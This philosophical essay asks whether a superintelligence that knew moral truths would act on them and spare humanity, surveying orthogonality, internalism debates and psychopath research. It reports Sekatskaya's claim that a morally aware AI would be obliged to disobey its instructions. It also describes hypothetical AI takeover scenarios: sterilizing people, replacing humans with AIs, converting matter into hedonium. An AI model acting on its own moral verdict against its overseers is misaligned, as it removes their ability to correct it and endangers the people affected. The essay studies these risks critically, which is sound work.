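# Would a Morally Good AI Spare Humanity? Moral Truth, Moral Motivation and Human Survival

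## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. They worry mostly about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People might be unable to control such a machine, and if its aims clashed with their survival, they would probably lose. This danger is called an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects (definitions differ on whether replacement by better beings counts). Dung (2024) notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the worry assumes a superintelligence might have morally bad goals.

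Some people doubt that it could. Ethics, they say, is a subject one can be better or worse at, and a machine that outthinks every human being in physics and mathematics will outthink them in ethics too. It will see that wiping out humanity is wrong, and so it will not do it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Moral truths exist.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them, it would act on them (the motivation premise).
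4. Acting on them, it would leave humanity alive (the survival premise).
5. So a superintelligence is no existential risk.

Premise 1 is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is right, slavery was wrong even in places where everybody approved of it. Premise 2 is that an intelligent enough mind can discover these truths. The motivation premise is that the machine's knowledge of right and wrong motivates it strongly enough to do the right thing, whatever else it wants. The survival premise is a claim about the content of morality, and it could be false even if the machine always did the right thing.

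Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly beyond what they support. An AI that kept humanity alive but powerless and wretched forever would satisfy premise 4, yet that outcome would still be an existential catastrophe. The premises also cover only superintelligence, whereas Dung grants in a footnote that an AI might overpower humanity by being better at a few strategically important things. Such an AI could become able to cause a catastrophe before it could understand that doing so was wrong.

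### Final goals and paperclips

The usual case against the argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as when a person saves money to buy a house. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph at right angles. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could use that skill for any end, such as counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculating the digits of pi.

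His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent, it would be extremely good at making paperclips and might turn the whole world into them, including people. It would do this because human bodies contain matter it could use, not because it bore anyone malice.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very stupid system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine any particular goal. The thesis could therefore be true even if nearly every superintelligence that anyone would actually build turned out to be decent. So it defeats the argument if premise 3 is supposed to hold for every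 possible superintelligence, but a defender can instead claim that a superintelligence would *probably* act on the moral truth. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an undated forum post, makes this weaker claim. It argues against a stronger version of the thesis, on which high intelligence puts hardly any constraint on an agent's goals, and concludes only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

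Bostrom also thinks that his thesis could survive the discovery of moral facts so compelling that anyone who fully grasped them would obey them, because a machine might plan impeccably and yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Strictly, this is an objection to premise 2. A defender can reply that a machine that can't grasp moral facts does not exceed humans in virtually all domains, and so is not a superintelligence. The definition supports this reply, but the machine would be about as dangerous whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

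### Who has held it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, but in 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. He recalls this in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He admitted that he did not know what morality ultimately was. By 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right at all, so nobody could justifiably object to it.

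Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. He saw this as a small flaw, and to fix it he had to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine that could not derive motives from pure logic. Working through the technical details gradually ruined the original idea. He concluded that he had confused what is right with what every possible mind would find compelling. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls being sure that even a "ghost of perfect emptiness", knowing nothing of morality, would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running some specific computation, which an empty mind doesn't have.

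He wrote these recollections after changing his mind, and they are critical of his younger self. Still, the early view as he describes it seems to have included no guarantee that humans would survive. The superintelligence would do what was right, and people would have to accept the result.

Philosophers disagreed about this long before computers. David Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire, so a mind could know everything and still want anything at all. Immanuel Kant held that morality is part of reason, so a fully rational being would be moral. Replacing "reason" with "intelligence" in Kant's view gives something close to premise 3. That substitution is questionable, because Kant's "reason" may already include morality, and a machine could then be extremely intelligent without being rational in his sense. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog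 sides with Hume. It argues that superintelligence could grow out of programs for fighting wars, playing the stock market, proving theorems or comforting lonely people, and that it would be odd if these all ended up with the same goals. The post adds that if reason does motivate agents to be moral, it does so only for agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be extremely effective without having any.

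The argument appeals to people partly because of what they think they have seen among humans. In a popular summary of his paper, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites Peter Singer's history of an expanding circle of concern, which began with family and tribe and grew to include people of other nations and races. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that people make a similar unspoken assumption about AI, so that they hear "more intelligent" and suppose "safer". None of this is strong evidence about machines. Both examples come from humans, and whatever made knowledge and decency go together there (if they did) may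 have been a shared upbringing or nature that a machine would lack. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder: kindness might be to its advantage, a kind disposition might last, or the AI might value human welfare for its own sake. They found each of them either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless somebody designs for it.

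Later authors have mostly tried to specify what one would have to believe for the argument to work. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism the Moral Realism Tall Order. He uses "cognitivism" to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is, though philosophers usually use the word for the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false. He uses "internalism" to mean that any such agent who knows the true morality must act in accordance with it. This is much stronger than what philosophers usually call motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings *some* motivation to act on it.

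Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if it did. He also illustrates what is at stake with a picture he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which all possible final goals are points in a space and a machine that revises its goals traces a path through it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, such a path could end almost anywhere. Under the Tall Order, every path ends at the goal that true morality prescribes. Between these extremes, there could be several endpoints, some much better for humans than others, and the designers would then need to start the machine near a good one.

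The Tall Order amounts to premises 1 to 3. Whether it would save anyone depends, in Häggström's words, on "what objective morality has to say about human extinction". He borrows Bostrom's case in which the true morality requires everyone to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong reason to convert all the matter it could reach into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce much less pleasure than the same matter could as hedonium, so the superintelligence would have reason to convert them too.

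Hendrycks's version has three premises: (1) moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which; (2) it is good for humans if AIs apply the true ones; and (3) AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations. He thinks any or all of these may be true, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them being true. The second premise requires more than human survival, since a morality could spare human lives and still be bad for the people living them. This closes one of the gaps noted above but makes the premise harder to defend.

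Hendrycks is unusual in making the content of morality a separate premise. The forum post has no such premise; its six steps run from moral realism to the conclusion that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, address it in a proviso that an ethical superintelligence would pose no risk unless ending the human species were the most ethical course. Dung addresses it in a footnote. Most people who discuss the argument seem to assume that a morally good machine would be good for humans, and to focus on whether the machine would be morally good.

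*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 16 November 2026) is one of the more recent defences of the argument. Sekatskaya calls the hoped-for outcome "natural alignment", where alignment means getting an AI's values to agree with human ones. She compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly all arrive at the same theorem, and if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about those too. She does not claim certainty, because nobody knows which values are true or how to discover them. She also believes that natural alignment fails if developers try to force it, because an autonomous agent will not willingly follow norms that others use to suppress it.

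She is less consistent about motivation. She insists that an agent can recognise an obligation without acting on it, and that a free agent can always choose to do wrong. Yet she also says that an AI with agency would depart from human values only to the extent that humans were wrong about the true values. That follows only if the AI does choose to do right, so her argument relies on stipulating that it is "a genuine moral agent", which again assumes the motivation premise.

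### Good by nature or good by design

Everything so far concerns an AI that becomes good because it is intelligent. People sometimes reach the same comforting conclusion by supposing that humans will *make* the AI good. Price and Vold write in *Living with artificial intelligence* that, for safety's sake, we want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". In this version, engineers give the machine the final goal of doing what is right, and it uses its intelligence to work out what that is. The argument now assumes that the engineers succeed, rather than that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it, so someone who agrees with Hume about motivation can consistently hope for this outcome.

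The argument still needs the survival premise. If people deliberately and successfully build a machine to do what is right, and ending humanity is right, the machine will end humanity precisely because the engineering worked. Sekatskaya makes a milder version of this point, that an AI that found its instructions conflicted with the true morality would be morally obliged to disobey them.

One can avoid the premise by programming an AI to want what we want, before it improves itself beyond our control. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss this proposal in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* and warn that what we want is complex and hard to specify. If humans want to survive, a machine that truly shared their wants would presumably keep them alive, whatever the moral truth might be. This project is easy to confuse with building a morally good AI, because most people assume that the right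 thing is also what they would want on reflection. Häggström describes the choice designers could face if the two differ. Suppose that maximising pleasure is the true morality but that machines are not bound to follow it. The designers could then give a superintelligence whatever values they pleased, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

### What morality would have to forbid

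"Acting on the moral truth leaves humanity alive" sounds like one claim. It covers several, because there is more than one way for a species to end and a moral code may rule out some of them and permit others. Morality might demand any of the following:

- that one not kill living humans;
- that one not prevent them from having descendants;
- that one keep the species going when it would otherwise die out;
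- that one not replace humanity with something better.

The argument needs a moral ban on both killing people and preventing them from having children. If only killing were banned, an AI could make everyone infertile and care for the last generation until it died out, which would take about 120 years at present lifespans. If only interfering with fertility were banned, an AI could still kill everyone. The ban on killing must also cover taking the land, food and energy that people live on, because a superintelligence with large projects might leave no room for people without ever attacking them.

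The duty to keep the species going is different, because it would require the AI to rescue humanity from threats the AI did not cause. Without this duty, an AI could do nothing while humanity died out because of an asteroid or because people lost interest in having children. The argument is meant to show that superintelligence is no danger, so it does not need to show that superintelligence would save people from everything else. The distinction is sometimes unclear, though. Hendrycks worries that AI companions, which are always patient and interested, will weaken people's ties to one another. If hardly anyone started a family as a result, it would be hard to say whether the AI had prevented people from having descendants or had only failed to keep the species going.

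The argument may need a separate ban on replacement, depending on how firm its other bans are. Replacement means ending humanity and creating other beings said to have equal or greater value. An AI can hardly impose it on unwilling people without killing them or stopping them from reproducing, so if both of those are wrong whatever the stakes, forced replacement is wrong too and needs no rule of its own. Many moral theories, however, let a large enough good outweigh the wrong of killing. Hendrycks imagines a utilitarian AI, one that aims at the greatest total pleasure of all sentient beings, and supposes that it might find that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with AIs. A rule against killing that gives way when enough is at stake offers little protection against an agent that can create enormous amounts of value, so the argument would then need a reason against replacement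 as such. It may also need one if people agree to make way for their successors, because a ban on killing or on preventing descendants might not apply.

### Realism and moral knowledge

Premises 1 and 2 are disputed. Hendrycks allows that moral claims may reflect real truths but finds the arguments for this far from decisive. He also points to how much people disagree about morality. Many people in the West consider arranged marriage unethical, while people in India accept it and are shocked that Westerners put their parents in retirement homes. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a common code either. Sekatskaya is right that disagreement does not show there is no moral truth, since people have disagreed about plenty of questions that had answers. But it does make it hard to guess what a superintelligence would find. A commenter on the forum post argues that if humans are wrong about morality,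 the correct view could look almost arbitrary to them.

Suppose both premises are true, so that there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know every one that mattered. How that knowledge would affect its behaviour is a separate question. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about humans.

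## Does believing that an act is right motivate a person to do it?

People who decide that they ought to do something usually feel some pull towards doing it. If a woman becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without any unease, her friends will wonder whether she meant it. Most other beliefs have no such effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) contrasts moral beliefs with the belief that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection, which motivates only people who have the infection and care about getting well.

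Michael Smith, who teaches at Princeton, wrote *The Moral Problem* (1994) about how hard this pull is to explain. The book starts from three claims, which Smith (2023) restates in *The Refined Moral Problem*. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Someone who judges that an act is right for her expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. If she judges that the act is right then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
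3. She is motivated to do something exactly when she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate things.

The third claim is Hume's view that a belief cannot motivate someone without a separate desire. A man walks to the fridge because he wants a beer and believes there is one inside. The belief alone would not make him get up, and he could have had it without wanting a beer.

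Each claim is plausible, but they are hard to hold together. Suppose Anna judges that she ought to give money to famine relief. By the first claim she has a belief. By the second she is motivated to give, and by the third that means she has a desire. But if beliefs and desires are separate, she could have had the belief without the desire. She would then have judged that she ought to give without being motivated to, which the second claim seems to rule out. (How firmly it rules this out depends on the words "other things being equal". As Star reports in *Smith, Michael*, an encyclopedia entry, the philosopher David Brink objected that only a very strong version of the second claim conflicts with the other two. Smith disagreed.)

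Defenders of the classic positions each reject one claim. A. J. Ayer rejected the first. As a non-cognitivist, he thought that moral judgements express attitudes that are neither true nor false, so someone who condemns theft already has the attitude that steers her away from it. Philippa Foot rejected the second and held that moral beliefs move only people who have a suitable desire. John McDowell rejected the third because he thought that seeing a situation correctly in moral terms can move a person by itself. Smith keeps all three and thinks they do not conflict when properly understood.

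Anyone who expects a superintelligence to discover the moral truth already accepts the first claim or something close to it, since there would be nothing to discover if moral judgements only expressed attitudes. They therefore can't use Ayer's easy explanation of moral motivation, and have to show that a *belief* about right and wrong motivates whoever holds it.

Hume's followers think that believing an act is right cannot by itself motivate a person to do it. Their most developed argument concerns how beliefs and desires respond to facts. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none ought to drop the belief. If she wants there to be milk, she can keep wanting it and go out and buy some. Philosophers say the two states have opposite directions of fit, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires push people to make the world fit them. It seems incoherent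 for one mental state to do both. Margaret Little replied that one state can have both directions of fit if they concern different things. A virtuous person's state of mind might be both a belief that something *ought* to happen and a desire for it to happen.

Other arguments are often inconclusive. Two people may both believe that they have a duty to relieve famine, yet only one writes a cheque to Oxfam, which suggests that the belief was not enough. But perhaps the other had a competing motive. Russ Shafer-Landau, who opposes Hume's view, describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school and drops out after discovering a love of carpentry. He thinks her belief motivated her to enrol, since she never had the desire. A Humean can answer that she wanted to please her parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's view is probably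 still the dominant one, but it is unclear how anyone could settle the dispute, because it is unclear whether it concerns concepts or psychology. Brain research may not help much either. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) points out that many of Hume's opponents already accept that a desire precedes every normal action, so the open question is whether that desire has to exist before the moral belief does.

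### Stating the claim precisely

Philosophers who accept the second claim in some form are motivational internalists. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, call the most basic version simple internalism. It comes to this:

*Necessarily, if A judges that she ought to do X, then A has some motivation to do X.*

Motivational internalists claim that a moral judgement necessarily motivates whoever makes it, at least to some degree. They usually mean that the concept of a moral judgement rules out complete indifference, as the concept of a bachelor rules out having a wife. This is a strong claim, because one coherent description of somebody who makes a moral judgement and is wholly unmoved would refute it, even if no such person has ever lived. Motivational externalists think that such a person is possible. On their view, a moral judgement motivates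 only with the help of a separate desire, which an agent may lack. They can still agree that nearly everyone has this desire and that moral judgements nearly always motivate people.

The formula can change in several places. One can add a condition:

*Necessarily, if A judges that she ought to do X, and A is rational, then A has some motivation to do X.*

This is conditional internalism. Other versions replace "rational" with "psychologically normal" or "morally perceptive". The simple version is unconditional because it applies to A whatever state she is in.

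A stronger version of the claim replaces "some motivation to do X" with "more motivation to do X than to do anything else". J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding this view. On his reading, whoever knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, "overruling any contrary inclinations", so Plato's philosopher-kings could have unchecked power because they had been educated to know it. Mackie thought that objective values would have to have this power if they existed, and he concluded that they don't exist because nothing in the world seems to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation. Realists reject it too, saying that somebody can grasp a moral fact and still suffer from weakness of will, or have a character that defeats whatever pull the fact exerts. Yet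 Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order uses "internalism" to mean something like Plato's version, and the motivation premise needs something about that strong.

Finally, some philosophers write "has a reason to do X" where the formula has "some motivation to do X", which changes the claim a great deal. Smith distinguishes motivating reasons, the psychological states that cause our actions, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify them. A heavy smoker has a normative reason to quit even on days when she has no desire to. Kant held that moral obligations give a reason to everyone with the rational capacities of an agent, whatever they want. If he was right, even the most callous person has a reason to be decent, though they may never act on it. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if that reason could move them, given the motives they already have.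 On his view, a callous enough person may have no reason to be decent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treats this dispute about reasons as quite separate from the dispute about moral judgement and motivation, though the word "internalism" appears in both.

All of these formulas concern what A *judges*, and those judgments can be wrong. If simple internalism is true, a man who sincerely believes that he ought to burn heretics has some motivation to burn them.

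### Voting for the other party

Smith's main evidence for internalism is that people's motives change when their moral opinions do. In his example, you have always voted for the libertarians, but a friend convinces you that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will also become motivated to vote for them. Smith asks where this new motivation comes from.

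An internalist can say that the new motivation came with the new judgement. An externalist has to find a desire that produced it, and *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer, 1997) explains why Smith thinks no acceptable desire is available. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may want a particular boat, or she may want any sloop at all. "I want to do what is right" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that she wants to do particular things, such as feeding the hungry, and believes they are right, which philosophers call a *de re* desire. Or it may mean that she wants to do whatever turns out to be right, which they call a *de dicto* desire.

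The *de dicto* desire explains your change of vote, because you wanted to do the right thing all along and changed your mind about what it is. The *de re* desire doesn't, because what you wanted before the conversation was to vote libertarian, and on the externalist's view you might have gone on wanting that while judging it wrong. But Smith objects to this account of how good people are motivated. Suppose a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and wants to save his wife only because he believes that it is right to. Most of us would think something had gone wrong with him. Good people care directly about their families, about justice and about other people's suffering, and Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about these only as instances of rightness. He argues that if externalism implies that all good people are motivated this way, it is false.

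Lillehammer points out that nobody in the story about the wife changes his mind, so we can learn little from it about what moves a good person who does change his mind. He also thinks that a plain desire to do right is often good. He imagines a woman who has grown tired of her husband and meets somebody charming at a party. At that moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her standing wish to do right keeps her from having one. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer who will be executed if the father goes to the police. If the father goes because he wants to do what is right, that may be to his credit, and it would be strange to insist that a good father must have an independent desire to send his son to his death.

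Other externalists deny that a good person needs to be as single-minded as Smith makes out. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes the desire to be moral as a concern for what is honest, fair, kind and considerate. This desire helps a good person get from judging that she ought to do something to wanting to do it, even if she doesn't think "this is the right thing to do" at the time. A wish to help someone may begin with the desire to be moral and later continue without it. David Copp suggested that a good person may be disposed to start wanting, directly, whatever she comes to believe is right. Brink thought that sympathy might explain much of this motivation. If Hume was right that sympathy is a deep part of human nature, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires, even though a being without sympathy is possible.

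Externalists need only one of these explanations to work. A person can love her family and also want to act rightly without making a fetish of morality.

The debate continues, and Bosco (2025) challenges the fetishism charge again in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* But the charge looks weak as a refutation of externalism.

Lillehammer also turns the charge of fetishism against Smith. Suppose a man comes to believe that morality requires him to drown disabled babies. It is far from obvious that he would be irrational if this belief did not motivate him, and someone who was motivated to follow his moral beliefs whatever they were might deserve to be called a fetishist.

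Even if Smith's argument worked, it starts from a fact about good and strong-willed people. Everyone agrees that when such people change their minds about what is right, they act on their new view. An externalist can say that this is part of what we mean by calling them good, and that we can learn nothing from it about someone who is clever and well informed but not good.

Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard instead base internalism on practical reason, the kind of reasoning that leads to action. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel compared morality with prudence. A woman who knows that she will be hungry tomorrow may buy food today, although she isn't hungry now. Nagel thought that her desire to provide for tomorrow comes from seeing a reason to do so, and he argued that other people's interests can move us in a similar way. Korsgaard added that people who are unmoved by morality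 are weaker evidence against internalism than they seem. Grief or rage can stop a person from taking even the obvious means to something she wants, yet nobody concludes that reason doesn't require her to take them. Likewise, if morality is a requirement of reason, it will move people only to the extent that they are rational. This argument defends the possibility that reason requires us to be moral, but doesn't establish that it does.

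### The amoralist

Imagine a man who can explain which acts are wrong and why, and who changes his mind when he hears a better argument, but who has no inclination to act on his moral beliefs. He isn't lying, confused or ill; his interest in ethics is purely intellectual. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and if such a person is possible, simple internalism is false.

Externalists think an amoralist, who believes an act is right but has no motivation to do it, is obviously possible because we can imagine one. Brink complained that internalists rule out amoralists by definition. Internalists then have trouble making sense of the sceptic who asks "Why be moral?", because that sceptic seems to know what morality requires and to want a reason to care.

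R. M. Hare replied that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", and mean only that other people call it wrong. Smith replied that amoralists have not mastered moral concepts. He compared them with someone blind from birth who has learnt to apply colour words reliably. She calls the right things red, but she arguably lacks the concept of red that sighted people have.

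Some real people surely do talk in inverted commas, but it is harder to believe that every possible amoralist must. The man described above argues with other people and sometimes persuades them, so he isn't just reporting what they think. One explanation of his behaviour is that he makes moral judgements and doesn't care. Svavarsdóttir adds that internalists owe us an argument for excluding this explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for real amoralists among psychopaths and people with brain injuries, with disputed results.

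Many internalists have instead weakened their claim. Consider an aid worker who has helped the sick and poor for 20 years because she thinks she ought to. One day she decides that she has done enough, and although she still thinks she ought to carry on, she no longer feels any motivation to. It would be odd to say that she has stopped making the judgement. But if someone had *never* cared about other people, it might seem odder to say that she judges a life of service to be good. Björklund and colleagues use the name "deferred internalism" for the view that fits both reactions. On this view, a person who judges that she ought to do X must either have some motivation to do X, or have a suitable link to related judgements that do motivate, because she made them in the past or because people in her community make them. Jamie Dreier accepted either link, while Jon Tresan focused on the community.

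Tresan's version also shows that moral belief and motivation could be necessarily connected even if the belief doesn't produce the motivation. Every planet necessarily orbits a star because we don't call something a planet unless it does, not because being a planet keeps it in orbit. Similarly, we may not call a belief a *moral* belief unless motivation accompanies beliefs of that kind in the believer's community. The belief could still be unable to motivate anyone by itself, as Hume thought. An amoralist surrounded by people who care would then have real moral beliefs and still do nothing about them.

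### When people stop caring

Depression is a more familiar difficulty. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that despair, illness or tiredness can leave people no longer attracted to what they still see as good. In 1996, Alfred Mele gave the example of a woman who became clinically depressed after her husband and children died in a plane crash. For years she had helped a sick uncle because she believed she was morally required to. Mele says she may still believe this but have no motivation left to help him.

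She means "required" sincerely, not just as a report of what other people call required, and she still has her moral concepts despite her grief. An internalist can doubt that she has no motivation at all. Michael Cholbi argues that depressed people do not show the complete lack of moral motivation that such examples assume, and simple internalism requires only a faint wish to help the uncle, even one too weak to make her act. But the example only has to be possible to count against simple internalism, and many internalists accept it and add a condition to their view.

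Dreier's condition is that the person is psychologically normal. Some philosophers explain this condition by treating a moral judgement as a disposition to act that takes effect only when the mind works normally, just as a fragile glass may survive a fall if someone has wrapped it. This explains how a depressed person can judge an act right without being motivated to do it. The explanation also depends heavily on what "normal" means, since what is normal for humans might be abnormal or absent in another kind of creature.

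Smith's condition is practical rationality. He holds that someone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Critics such as Adina Roskies suspect that this claim is empty, because it is true by definition if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best.

Smith holds that to believe an act is right is, roughly, to believe that a fully rational version of yourself would want you to do it. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is inconsistent in a way that is open to rational criticism. This lets Smith keep all three of his original claims: the judgement is a belief, the desire is separate from it, and rationality requires anyone who makes the judgement to have the desire.

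On Smith's account, morality is objective only if all fully rational agents would end up with the same relevant desires. Otherwise, what is right would vary with what each of them happened to want. In 1994 he was hopeful that they would agree, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that the book's argument for this fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments and make their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian. Shcanlon ends up with a version of deontology, the family of theories that require or forbid some acts for reasons other than the goodness of their results. Smith could not say which of them had reasoned badly without already knowing what is desirable, which is what he had hoped to establish. He now tries to derive morality from what it is to be an agent.

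Smith's defence of a rational link between moral belief and motivation is the best known, but it makes the existence of moral facts depend on a claim he has not been able to prove in the way he first intended. As Star describes his view, either fully rational people would agree in their basic desires or there are no moral facts. Externalists see a third possibility, that there are moral facts which some rational people don't care about.

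### Decisive motivation, or only some?

The versions differ in whom they cover and in how much motivation they promise.

| View | Whom it covers | What it promises them | Who may judge an act right and not care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato, as Mackie reads him | Everyone who knows the good | Decisive motivation | Nobody who knows the good |
| Simple internalism | Everyone who makes a moral judgement | Some motivation | Nobody |
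| Normality condition (Dreier) | Psychologically normal people | Some motivation | Depressed people, and perhaps any unusual mind |
| Rationality condition (Smith) | Practically rational agents | Some motivation | Irrational agents |
| Moral perception (McDowell) | People who fully see what matters morally in a situation | Reliable right action, in the virtuous | People who judge correctly without seeing it that way |
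| Deferred internalism | People with a suitable past or community | Nothing on a given occasion | Anyone with the right background |
| Externalism | People with a suitable desire | As much as the desire supplies | Anyone without one |

Only the view in the first row implies that everyone who knows what is good has decisive motivation to do it, and contemporary philosophers don't defend that view. Simple internalism also applies to everyone, but it requires only some motivation, so an agent could satisfy it while doing terrible things. For example, a man who embezzles from a charity satisfies it if he feels a twinge of reluctance.

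McDowell's view comes closest to supporting the motivation premise. On views like his, a virtuous person's whole outlook on how to live leads her to see someone's need as calling for help, and seeing it this way reliably moves her to act without a separate motive. But somebody can believe the correct moral verdict without having this outlook, and so may not be moved to act. If we say that such a person doesn't fully know what is right, we keep the link between knowledge and action but make knowledge harder to acquire. Anyone arguing from intelligence then also has to show that intelligence is enough to acquire the outlook.

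Smith's condition looks more promising for a very intelligent agent, which we would expect to be less prone to weakness of will. But Smith claims only that a rational agent will have some motivation to do what it believes is right. He also thinks that things can be desirable in nonmoral ways, so a rational agent that saw both kinds of value might act on the nonmoral kind. Ruling this out would require showing that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, which is a different and more ambitious claim than internalism.

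Knowing whether a philosopher is an internalist tells us little about when they expect moral beliefs to motivate. Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate without any help from desire, but that exhaustion, serious depression or overwhelming contrary impulses can stop them. He counts this as externalism, while Smith allows for failures in much the same conditions and counts his view as internalism. Brink, an externalist, expects moral motivation among human beings to be "widespread and predictable" because of what human beings are like, and an internalist who adds a normality condition expects much the same of them. Neither could guarantee that a mind with no sympathy and no wish to be moral would do the right thing. Brink would say that its moral beliefs might not move it, and the internalist would say that it was not normal or that its beliefs were not really moral ones.

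## What do studies of human beings show about moral belief and action?

Observations could not establish motivational internalism. Even if psychologists tested everyone alive and found that moral judgements motivated all of them, an externalist could still say that the motivation came from a desire all humans happen to share. One real amoralist would refute simple internalism, however, and some researchers have looked for one. Others have measured how strongly people's moral opinions affect what they do. Their results can't settle the philosophers' dispute, but they do bear on the motivation premise, because people who expect a wise machine to behave well often have wise humans in mind.

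### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for people who judge an act wrong but have no motivation to refrain from it. They usually have normal intelligence and can explain the rules other people live by, yet they hurt people without guilt or remorse. Nearly all the research is about whether they really judge their actions wrong, rather than whether they have any motivation to refrain.

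In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this with a task that Elliot Turiel had developed for children, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The experimenter tells a child about a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it. By age four, most children think that hitting someone would still be wrong but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. Turiel concluded that they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all held on charges of murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded in the same way to both kinds of rule.

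Several philosophers inferred that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine wrote that psychopaths do not mean what the rest of us mean by moral words. If so, psychopaths use those words only in inverted commas, as Hare said amoralists do, and are not counterexamples to internalism.

But Blair's psychopaths failed the task by treating conventional rules as moral ones, claiming that breaking them would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. One would expect people who can't see anything specially wrong with hurting others to make the opposite mistake and treat moral rules as conventional. The psychopaths may have condemned every violation because they were prisoners who hoped to look reformed.

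Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the items were moral transgressions and half conventional. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted them. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not yet enough data to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

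The new format may have made the task too easy. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that telling people how many items belong in each category helps them guess, and that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the prisoners' answers. A clever person can work out which acts *other people* call moral wrongs, which is what someone who uses moral words in inverted commas would know. The total score on the psychopathy checklist did not predict worse performance, but the part that measures emotional deficits did.

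It is also unclear whether Turiel's task identifies moral judgements. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which children stopped treating moral and conventional transgressions differently when they considered the two equally serious. If ordinary children can fail the task, a psychopath's failure is weak evidence that he lacks moral concepts. Victor Kumar thinks psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments", which would make them poor evidence for either side.

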